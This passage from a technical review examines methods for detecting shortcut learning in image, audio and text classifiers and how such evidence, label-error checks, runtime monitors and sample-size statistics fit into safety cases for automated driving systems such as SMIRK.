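A single map may miss a pattern that occurs in only some images, so in *Discovery and Spatial Characterisation of Multiple Shortcut Groups*, Achara, Manickam and colleagues (2026) looked for patterns across whole datasets. Their audit compares three networks: the one under examination, a reference network trained for the same task on balanced data, and a network trained to recognise a suspect attribute, such as the patient's sex.

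For each image, the audit ranks small regions by their influence on each network. Let *u* be the ranking for the network under examination, *v* the ranking for the attribute network and *w* the ranking for the reference network. The audit uses linear regression to remove from *u* and *v* whatever *w* can predict, then computes

shortcut score = correlation between what remains of *u* and what remains of *v*.

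A high score means that the examined network and the attribute network favour the same regions more than the task explains. The researchers then sort the images into eight recurring patterns. On celebrity portraits, the ten images that best matched one pattern were mostly of blond men, and the network got the hair colour wrong in nine of the ten. On chest X-rays, weakening the suspect regions and strengthening the task regions inside one type of network reduced the accuracy gap between the best and worst groups from 36.9 to 24.1 percentage points. The patterns therefore carry information that affects the model's decisions.

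But the audit finds several patterns linked to one attribute, and someone has to name that attribute in advance. It also needs labels for the attribute to balance the reference data. An earlier version, in *Localising Shortcut Learning in Pixel Space* (Achara, Triantafillou and colleagues, 2025), can test for cues that people cannot see, such as signs of sex in brain scans, but has the same requirement. The 2026 study suggests first using a separate search to propose attributes. The researchers also made the shortcuts strong on purpose, and in the portraits and chest X-rays the attribute agreed with the planted correlation in 90% of the training images.

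An audio study comes closer to finding a cue without a name. Bolaños, Ferrer and Fuentes (2026), in *Uncovering Shortcut Learning in Audio Classifiers by Discovering Recurring Concepts*, trained networks to recognise five kinds of sound. They used real recordings but selected them so that, for example, every clip of applause also contained laughter. When they tested the networks on clips without the accompanying sound, four of the five did significantly worse:

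| Sound to recognise | Accompanying sound | Recall with it | Recall without it | What the search reported |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Applause | Laughter | 0.94 | 0.87 | "Laughter" |
| Car | Male speech | 0.90 | 0.77 | "Male speech" |
| Liquid | Female speech | 0.85 | 0.58 | "Speaking" |
| Bird | Wind | 0.89 | 0.71 | "Continuous sound" |
| Dog | Clock | 0.79 | 0.80 | No clock |

Recall here is the average of the shares of target and non-target clips that the network classified correctly.

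The search doesn't require anyone to specify which accompanying sound to look for. It silences short segments of a clip to find the ones that most affect the network's answer. Six audio-language models then describe these segments, and a language model condenses the descriptions of 30 clips into a few recurring concepts. The search keeps a concept if at least three of the six models produced it.

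The search clearly identified three of the four learned shortcuts. It described the fourth, wind, as "continuous sound", which was too vague to identify it, although a person could probably work it out by listening to the clips. The search raised no false alarms about the planted sounds, either for the dog network or for five networks trained on clips without the accompanying sounds. But for one of those five, which recognised applause, it reported "beep" and "explosion". The "beeps" may have been fragments of music, and the "explosions" were probably applause that the audio models had misidentified. A developer auditing an unknown model would have to investigate such reports without already knowing which shortcuts the model had learned.

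### Searching for groups of failures

Developers can sort the errors that an object detector already makes. *GH-ESD* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2025) uses a language model to generate conditions that might cause errors, such as "bicycle lying on the ground", some from general knowledge and others from descriptions of the images. A vision-language model scores how well each object fits a condition, and the method keeps the condition if errors become more common as the score rises.

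The Apple researchers tested the method on natural errors in more than 12,000 images from COCO, KITTI and a set of face photographs. The method's precision among the ten top-ranked results was 0.73, compared with 0.63 for the best alternative. However, three experts had defined the groups that counted as correct, and the researchers had removed every error outside those groups. The test therefore measures how well the method recovers groups that people had already noticed.

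A search based on errors also needs some errors to work with. *UNMASK* (2026), a method for text classifiers, makes this requirement explicit. It proposes a cue that seems to go with some label *k*, then looks at texts that contain the cue but have a different label. It compares

*P*(model predicts *k* | cue present, correct label is not *k*)

with the corresponding rate when the cue is absent. If the first rate is significantly higher, the method goes on to edit the texts and test whether the cue causes the prediction. If the cue occurs only with label *k*, there are no texts for the initial comparison. The same would happen with stop signs if every pole in the dataset carried one. No group of failures would reveal the shortcut, although erasing the signs still could.

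### What success on planted shortcuts supports

Most detection rates come from tests in which researchers planted the shortcuts, because calculating a rate requires knowing how many there were to find. The researchers choose both the cue and its strength. *A multimodal slice discovery framework for systematic failure detection and explanation* (2026), for instance, set a correlation of 0.7 between medical devices and the absence of a collapsed lung. *UNBOX* (2026) used only a classifier's output probabilities to recover "water" and "branch" as cues in Waterbirds, where the background cue is also planted.

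Such results show that a method can find cues of that kind and strength, but they give little idea of how often it would find cues that are weaker or hard to put into words. The samples are also tiny. Even for similar planted sounds, finding three of four shortcuts is compatible, at 95% confidence, with a true detection rate from 19% to 99%. No false alarms in six networks is compatible with a false-alarm rate of up to 39%.

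Natural shortcuts are more realistic than artificial ones, and finding one shows that a method can work outside an artificial test. But studies of natural shortcuts usually cannot supply a detection rate, because nobody knows how many the method missed. Researchers found that networks were using chest drains and pacemakers, for example, but they do not know how many other cues the same networks used.

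### When a search finds nothing

Suppose that a developer initially gives a probability *q* to the model using a harmful shortcut. Let *d* be the chance that the search would reveal such a shortcut and *f* the chance of a false alarm if there is none. If the search finds nothing, the probability that the model uses a shortcut becomes

*q*(1 − *d*) / [*q*(1 − *d*) + (1 − *q*)(1 − *f*)].

With *q* at 50% and no false alarms, the result depends entirely on *d*:

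| Chance that the search would reveal the shortcut | Probability of a shortcut after finding nothing |
|---|---|
| 0% | 50% |
| 19% | 45% |
| 75% | 20% |
| 95% | 5% |
| 99% | 1% |

The audio study's range of 19% to 99% therefore means the search could be anything from nearly worthless to nearly conclusive. To show a success rate of at least 95% with 95% confidence, a developer would have to plant 59 independent cues and find them all, as with images in a coverage cell. The developer could run this trial on the actual dataset, with cues of varying strength, but the result would apply only to cues like those planted.

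Cues that a search cannot detect lower *d*, the probability that the search finds a shortcut if one exists. If half of the plausible cues are undetectable and the search finds 75% of the rest, *d* is 37.5%. Finding nothing then reduces the probability of a shortcut only from 50% to 38%.

Using several methods helps if they miss different shortcuts. If two independent searches would each find 75% of shortcuts and neither finds one, the probability that a shortcut exists falls from 50% to about 6%. If both miss the same cues, the second search adds nothing and the probability stays at 20%, the level after the first search. Testing at a second hospital and scrambling the pixels would both miss a chest drain that is common at both hospitals and barely changes the number of pixels at each brightness level. Masking the lungs might expose it, but only if enough of the tube lies outside the mask.

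Some cues may also match the label in every dataset the developer can obtain. Oh and Jin (2026), in *Reliability, Faithfulness, and the Limits of Post-hoc Explanations of Opaque Scientific Models*, argue that accurate predictions and a correct account of what a model uses do not show that the model works the way the world does. They are writing about scientific discovery, but the argument also applies here. Even with a perfect explanation that highlights a pole, a developer needs knowledge of road signs, or a new photograph of a sign without a pole, to establish that the pole is irrelevant.

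A search that finds nothing is good evidence against the kinds of cue that the developer has shown it can detect in this model and data. It is only weak evidence against unknown kinds of cue, because nobody has measured how often current methods find them.

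## How can a safety case answer these objections?

A search for shortcuts that finds nothing is one piece of evidence, which developers still have to build into an argument that a reviewer can check. Standards and laws now require attention to data quality, but they leave most testing decisions to developers.

### What standards and law require

*Dataset Safety in Autonomous Driving* (Abbaspour, Patil and colleagues at Qualcomm, 2025) describes a way to build datasets in line with ISO/PAS 8800, a specification for AI safety in road vehicles. Developers analyse how shortcomings in the data could cause hazards, write safety requirements for the dataset, and verify them from collection and labelling through to maintenance. The risks include poor performance in scenarios missing from the training data, which is a coverage problem rather than a shortcut. Abbaspour and colleagues regard existing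 standards as high-level guidance and propose adding measurable requirements. Developers would therefore probably have to decide for themselves how to test for shortcuts and how many label errors to tolerate.

The European Union's AI Act is more explicit about errors. According to the European Commission's *Article 10*, the data for training, validating and testing a high-risk system must be sufficiently representative and "to the best extent possible, free of errors and complete" for the system's purpose. The article sets no maximum error rate. Developers must also manage labelling properly, look for biases that could affect health and safety, and identify gaps in the data. The rule on biases could cover a correlation between hospital and diagnosis, for example, but the rule applies to the data, so complying with it does not show what a model learned.

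These rules do not apply yet. The European Parliament's briefing *AI Act* (2025, last updated October 2026) gives start dates of 2 December 2027 for the high-risk uses listed in the Act's Annex III and 2 August 2028 for AI in products that other EU laws already regulate. Legislators postponed the dates partly because the supporting technical standards were late. By October 2026, the European standards bodies had published one standard for high-risk systems, on quality management, and were still developing the rest.

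Article 10 will not apply directly to cars, because it is not among the few provisions of the Act that apply to vehicles and other products under certain sectoral laws, according to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 2*. Instead, the European Commission's *Article 109* requires regulators to take the Act's requirements for high-risk systems into account when they write detailed rules under the EU's vehicle-safety regulation. That duty took effect on 27 July 2026, according to *Article 113 entry into force and application*.

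### SMIRK, a pedestrian-braking system

*Ergo, SMIRK is Safe* (Borg, Henriksson and colleagues, 2022) presents a complete safety case for the machine-learning component of SMIRK, an emergency-braking system that runs in a driving simulator. The safety case follows AMLAS, a method from the University of York. When SMIRK's radar detects an object less than four seconds from a collision, a YOLOv5 detector checks the camera image for a pedestrian. If it finds one, a monitor checks whether the object resembles the training data before the car brakes. The operating domain is deliberately limited to a country road in clear daylight, with no other traffic and at most one pedestrian.

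The team wrote 20 data requirements under the four AMLAS headings of relevance, completeness, balance and accuracy. For completeness, they scripted 616 scenarios for each of eight pedestrian figures, varying the figure's speed, direction and position. Every combination on their list therefore has data, which is much easier to achieve in a simulator than on real roads. They also used different figures for training and testing: two men and a woman in casual or business clothes for training, and a businesswoman, a child and a male construction worker for the final test. This split checks for memorised clothing better than a random split would.

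The background barely changes apart from moving clouds, and in most images anything that stands out from it is a pedestrian, so a detector could do well by reporting any object on the road. Borg and colleagues seem to have encountered this shortcut, because they found that the model could distinguish pedestrians from simple shapes only if the development data included some images of cylinders, which made up 0.23% of the data. Even then, the detector sometimes reported cones, spheres and pyramids as pedestrians, and it stayed within its false-alarm limit only with the monitor's help. The test plan varies the pedestrian, the shapes and the car's speed, but not the scenery, so it cannot show whether the detector relies on that particular road.

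The simulator supplies the labels, so no pedestrian is missed because an annotator was tired. The team also inspected a sample by hand. Exact labels can still be unhelpful. In one image, a single visible pixel below a pedestrian's arm probably stretched the correct box so far that the detector's smaller box counted as a false alarm. A version of SMIRK for real roads would need labels from people or other models, and the safety case contains no estimate of how often those labels would be wrong.

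SMIRK's results also show why the limit in a requirement should apply to each cell. With the monitor on, the system missed a pedestrian in 3.2% of the images within 50 metres, well below its 7% limit. But when the pedestrian was only partly in view at the edge of the image, it missed 226 of 1,031, or 22%. Borg and colleagues report this weakness, but the 7% limit applied only to the average.

SMIRK's safety case is therefore strong on coverage and avoids most human labelling errors by construction. It only partly tests for shortcuts, using the unfamiliar figures and shapes.

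### Label requirements for a driverless train

*Landscape of AI safety concerns* (Schnitzer, Kilian and colleagues, 2024) starts from a list of known problems with AI instead of a list of operating conditions. For each problem, developers set goals, turn them into requirements that a system either meets or fails, and gather evidence. The worked example is a driverless regional train with a component that marks which pixels in a camera image show the track.

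For inaccurate labels, the method produces five requirements:

- The labelling process follows quality guidelines, which settle questions such as whether "track" means only the metal rails.
- Annotators pass a test on the guidelines.
- A human inspector reviews more than *x*% of the labels.
- A model trained on inaccurate labels performs almost as well as one trained on accurate labels, when both face the same accurately labelled test.
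- People correct or exclude any image that confident learning, the automatic method that Northcutt and colleagues used, flags as suspicious.

This addresses label errors much more directly than a coverage count does, but three of the requirements leave gaps. Developers can meet the third by reporting that they reviewed *x*% of the labels, whatever error rate they found. The fourth measures how label errors affect training, but it relies on an accurate test set, so it does not correct a failure rate measured with wrong labels. It is also informative only if the inaccurate labels imitate realistic mistakes, and Schnitzer and colleagues themselves consider systematic errors more harmful than random ones. The fifth could make a test too easy, because confident learning flags images whose labels differ from a model's predictions, and some of those images are correctly labelled but difficult.

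Shortcuts are not among the three problems the example works through. The example's robustness requirements set a minimum score for each listed condition, such as sensor noise or bad weather, which is close to testing coverage cells. The most relevant requirement is a "counterfactual analysis" that looks for conditions nobody listed, but the example does not specify how to do this. Another requirement is to compare the network's internal activity on real and synthetic images. This might expose a model that processes the two differently, but not one that uses the same shortcut on both.

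Schnitzer and colleagues leave every threshold as a symbol and report no measurements. They do not claim that the proposed evidence would be sufficient. The example therefore shows how to write requirements about labels, but not whether a real train detector could meet them.

### An argument for a pedestrian detector

In an invented example, developers are testing a pedestrian detector for town roads. They list light (day or night), weather (clear, rain or fog) and occlusion (mostly visible or mostly hidden), which makes 12 cells. The detector may miss at most 2% of pedestrians in any cell. The developers allow 1% for misses that the test records and 1% for misses that faulty labels hide. Each sample is one encounter between the car and a pedestrian, so a long video of the same person counts once.

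| Claim | Supporting evidence | What would refute it | Residual doubt |
|---|---|---|---|
| In each cell, the detector misses at most 1% of labelled pedestrians | At most 3 misses in 1,000 new encounters per cell | 18 or more misses in a cell | Unusual encounters within a cell |
| Removing a listed cue makes it lose at most 1% of the pedestrians it had found | At most 3 lost in 1,000 pairs of images per cue | 18 or more lost for a cue | Cues nobody listed; unrealistic edits |
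| The first claim also holds in a town that supplied no training data | The same cell test, with footage and labels from other teams | 18 or more misses in a cell there | Cues common to both towns |
| In each cell, at most 1% of pedestrians are both unlabelled and missed | Blind re-annotation finds at most 1 such case among 600 pedestrians per cell | 12 or more such cases in a cell | People whom the new annotators also overlook |

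Each count supports or refutes its claim at 97.5% confidence. A result between the two counts does neither, so the developers need more data. Together, the first and last claims imply that the total miss rate in a given cell is at most 2%, with 95% confidence.

The developers could support the first claim with only 368 encounters per cell if the detector missed nobody. But even a good detector, with a true miss rate of 0.1% (a tenth of the limit), would have only about a 1% chance of passing that test in all 12 cells. With 1,000 encounters and three permitted misses per cell, its chance would be about 80%.

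These bounds answer the doubt about shortcuts only for cues that vary within each cell's footage.

In an intervention test, the developers list cues that the detector might plausibly rely on, such as marked crossings, pavements and other pedestrians nearby. For each cue, they take images in which the detector finds the pedestrian, remove the cue and count how many pedestrians it then misses. They set the 1% limit on misses before running the test, so they cannot choose a more lenient one after seeing the result.

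Editing an image can itself make the detector miss a person, so the developers need a control edit that leaves the cue in place, and some real photographs of the same person on and off a crossing. They should also plant a shortcut in a copy of the detector and confirm that the test exposes it.

If the edited images represent the pedestrians that the car will meet, this evidence also covers a change that a random sample of today's roads cannot. Even if a cue disappeared completely, the detector would lose at most 1% of the pedestrians it now finds. This limit applies to one cue at a time, and removing two together could have a larger effect.

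Footage from a second town can reveal cues that nobody listed, if those cues differ between the towns. A different team should record it and different annotators should label it, since filming and labelling habits can also create cues. Schnitzer and colleagues point out that such comparisons need datasets with similar proportions of other conditions, which is a reason to compare the towns cell by cell. Pedestrians may keep to the pavement in both towns, so the developers could choose a second town with few pavements or marked crossings.

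For the last claim, the developers use **blind re-annotation** on footage chosen at random, without regard to the detector's mistakes. New annotators, who see neither the old labels nor the detector's output, mark every pedestrian according to written rules. They can use laser measurements and later frames, in which a distant person has come closer. The developers then count the pedestrians that both the original labels and the detector missed.

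Suppose the cell for mostly hidden pedestrians in fog at night has 2 recorded misses in 1,000 encounters, and the new annotators find 5 hidden misses among 600 pedestrians. The corrected estimate is

0.2% + 0.8% = 1.0%,

five times the recorded rate. The upper bounds on the two parts are about 0.7% and 1.9%, so the total could be as high as 2.7%. This doesn't prove that the detector breaks the 2% limit, but the developers can no longer claim that it meets the limit in this cell. They would have to collect more data, improve the detector or keep the car out of night-time fog.

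The calculation also assumes that all 1,000 recorded pedestrians are real. If some labels are on posts or statues, the developers need to allow for these errors too, and they can estimate the allowance from the same re-annotation.

### Fifty million samples

This argument requires 24,000 encounters in the two towns, plus the edited images and the re-annotation, and it covers only 12 cells with a lenient limit. More cells and stricter limits quickly increase the data required. To show with 95% confidence that an error rate is below 0.1%, a tester needs 2,995 samples with no errors. Showing this for each of the 16,856 cells in the road-sign example takes about 50.5 million samples.

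Even this understates the number of samples needed. If every cell had an error rate just above the limit, about 5% of them, or 840 cells, would still pass by chance. To be 95% confident that no such cell passes, the tester would need 12,722 samples in each cell, or about 214 million in total. A model with a true error rate of 0.01%, ten times better than required, would make at least one error in about a quarter of the cells even in the smaller test.

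Developers can save samples by pooling cells, but to make a claim about each cell they must then assume that the cells have similar error rates. Suppose they combine 100 equally common cells and see no errors in 3,000 samples. The average error rate is below 0.1%, but each cell supplied only 30 samples, so the error rate in any one of them could still be as high as 9.5%.

A statistical model can make a weaker assumption, for instance that fog multiplies the odds of an error by the same factor by day and by night. With such a rule for every attribute and for the 43 sign classes, 62 numbers describe all 16,856 cells. But a shortcut breaks this assumption. In the artificial task of Puli and colleagues, the trained model was about 90% accurate where label and cue agreed and 30% accurate where they conflicted. If the four cells have equal weight, accuracy averages 60% for both labels and for both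 values of the cue. A statistical model that treats label and cue separately would therefore predict 60% in every cell and hide the shortcut.

Adding a separate effect for every pair of values would reveal it and raise the count from 62 numbers to 980, which is still far fewer than 16,856. A failure that occurs only when three conditions coincide could remain hidden, however. Borg and colleagues accepted a similar risk when they tested the whole braking system. Of 2,430 possible pedestrian scenarios, they ran 25 that together included every pair of values. SMIRK braked in all 25 and avoided a collision in 23.

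Pooling is easier to defend where mistakes matter less, so developers could test 100 safety-critical cells separately to the 0.1% limit, with about 300,000 samples in total, and pool the rest. They would have to justify the choice of critical cells from the vehicle's safety analysis, because choosing cells where the model did well could leave the most dangerous ones in the pool.

### A narrower domain and a second sensor

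Developers can also rely less on the model, most simply by narrowing the operating domain. In the road-sign example, excluding fog and snow would leave 7,224 cells and cut the number of test samples needed from 50.5 million to about 21.6 million. In the pedestrian example, excluding fog would remove the cell that failed.

If a safety case excludes fog from the operating domain, the car has to recognise fog. If it uses the same camera and similar training data to do so, one fault could affect both the detector and the check on its operating domain. Excluding fog does not remove a shortcut that also works in clear weather. Narrowing the domain can even make shortcuts easier to learn, because less varied data contain fewer examples where they fail. In SMIRK, the road was nearly empty, so "any object" was a good rule for finding pedestrians until the team added cylinders.

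A second sensor helps only to the extent that it fails on different occasions from the first. Suppose a camera and a radar each miss 1% of pedestrians, and the car brakes when either detects one. If their misses are independent, the car misses 0.01% of pedestrians. If half of the camera's misses have a cause that also makes the radar miss, such as a parked van hiding the pedestrian, the car misses at least 0.5%, which is fifty times as many.

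The miss rate also depends on how the car combines the sensors. SMIRK brakes only when both the radar and the camera respond. This reduces false braking, but if the same two sensors missed pedestrians independently, SMIRK would miss about 2% of them, more than either sensor alone.

Two sensor systems can also share faults through their training data. If developers train both on the same labels, both may learn to ignore people the annotators overlooked. A radar cannot detect the paint of a marked crossing, but both systems could still learn that pedestrians usually come from the side of the road. Developers would need about 30,000 encounters with no joint miss to show, without assuming independence, that the two together miss fewer than 0.01% of pedestrians.

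Simulated sensors add their own problem. SMIRK's simulator gave all pedestrians the same radar signature and all shapes a simpler one. Borg and colleagues acknowledge that more elaborate signatures might have changed the system's results.

### Monitors that accept the cue

A runtime monitor checks for inputs that differ from the training data, so that the system can avoid relying on the model's output for them. Ming, Yin and Li (2021) tested whether shortcuts weaken such monitors in *On the Impact of Spurious Correlation for Out-of-Distribution Detection*. They trained networks to separate waterbirds from landbirds, varying how often each type of bird appeared on its matching background. They then showed the networks pictures without birds, which a monitor should reject. Some were empty scenes of water or land like the training backgrounds, and others were unrelated pictures. They set the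 monitor's threshold to accept 95% of ordinary bird images.

| Pictures that the monitor should reject | Wrongly accepted, 50% matching backgrounds | Wrongly accepted, 70% matching | Wrongly accepted, 90% matching |
|---|---|---|---|
| Empty water or land scenes | 59.9% | 74.2% | 74.4% |
| Unrelated scenes (iSUN) | 19.7% | 43.2% | 57.4% |
| House numbers (SVHN) | 15.3% | 25.5% | 43.9% |

At 50%, the background carries no information about the bird. As the correlation grew, the monitor accepted more pictures of every kind. Results varied considerably between the four runs in each setting, so the exact size of the increase is uncertain. But empty water and land scenes were always the hardest to reject, and the networks classified 93.9% of the water scenes as waterbirds.

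Better monitors solved only part of the problem. Ming and colleagues compared five methods at the 70% setting. The best two, which examine the network's internal representation instead of just its output, wrongly accepted fewer than 1% of the unrelated pictures but still accepted 58% and 69% of the empty water and land scenes. One of these methods did much better on coloured digits, accepting only 4.3% of the images that contained the misleading colour, so a shortcut does not defeat every monitor on every task.

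For a pedestrian detector, the equivalent error is reporting a person at an empty crossing. The experiment did not test the more dangerous case, in which the detector misses someone because the usual cue is absent.

SMIRK's monitor, published a year later, could not have corrected that kind of miss, because it examines an image only after the detector has reported a pedestrian. It uses a network to compress and reconstruct the detected object, and rejects the detection if the reconstruction is poor, treating this as a sign that the object is unfamiliar. In the final test, the monitor rejected every simple shape and cut false alarms within 80 metres from 330 to 23, but missed pedestrians within 50 metres rose from 165 to 2,927.

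The construction worker accounted for 92% of the additional misses. His miss rate rose from 0.08% to 3.8%, while the businesswoman's hardly changed. Presumably his work clothes looked unlike anything in the monitor's training data. A monitor trained on the same narrow data as the detector can therefore turn a gap in that data into a new failure, even where the detector worked correctly. Borg and colleagues also switched the monitor off for objects within 10 metres, where it was unreliable.

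A monitor that slows the car in unfamiliar scenes, whether or not the detector has found anyone, could help protect missed pedestrians. Its developers would still have to show that it treats scenes without the usual cue as unfamiliar. They could test this with the images from the intervention tests, which show the same pedestrians with and without the cue.

### Evidence from the road

Once cars are in use, developers can collect far more data than any test programme can. Abbaspour and colleagues describe the usual loop, in which a company flags suspected model or label errors, relabels those cases, retrains the model and sends it back to the cars. They report that by early 2026 Tesla had gathered more than 9 billion miles of supervised driving, and Waymo was using an automatic critic to find poor driving in over 100 million autonomous miles.

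Such data can reveal cues that nobody thought of before deployment, but only if the mistake is flagged. If the detector misses a pedestrian who then steps back onto the pavement, there may be no braking, no complaint and no low-confidence detection to flag. Automatic labelling may not correct the mistake either, because the labelling model may miss the same people as the model in the car. A large collection of flagged cases can help improve the detector, but it does not show how many mistakes went unflagged.

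Developers can estimate that number by also selecting field footage at random and having people annotate it blind, as in the worked argument. The random footage shows whether a cue has become a worse guide to the label and how often each cell occurs in use, which developers need to know to weight their test results. They also have to repeat the cell and intervention tests after each retraining, since the new model may have learned a different shortcut from the new data.
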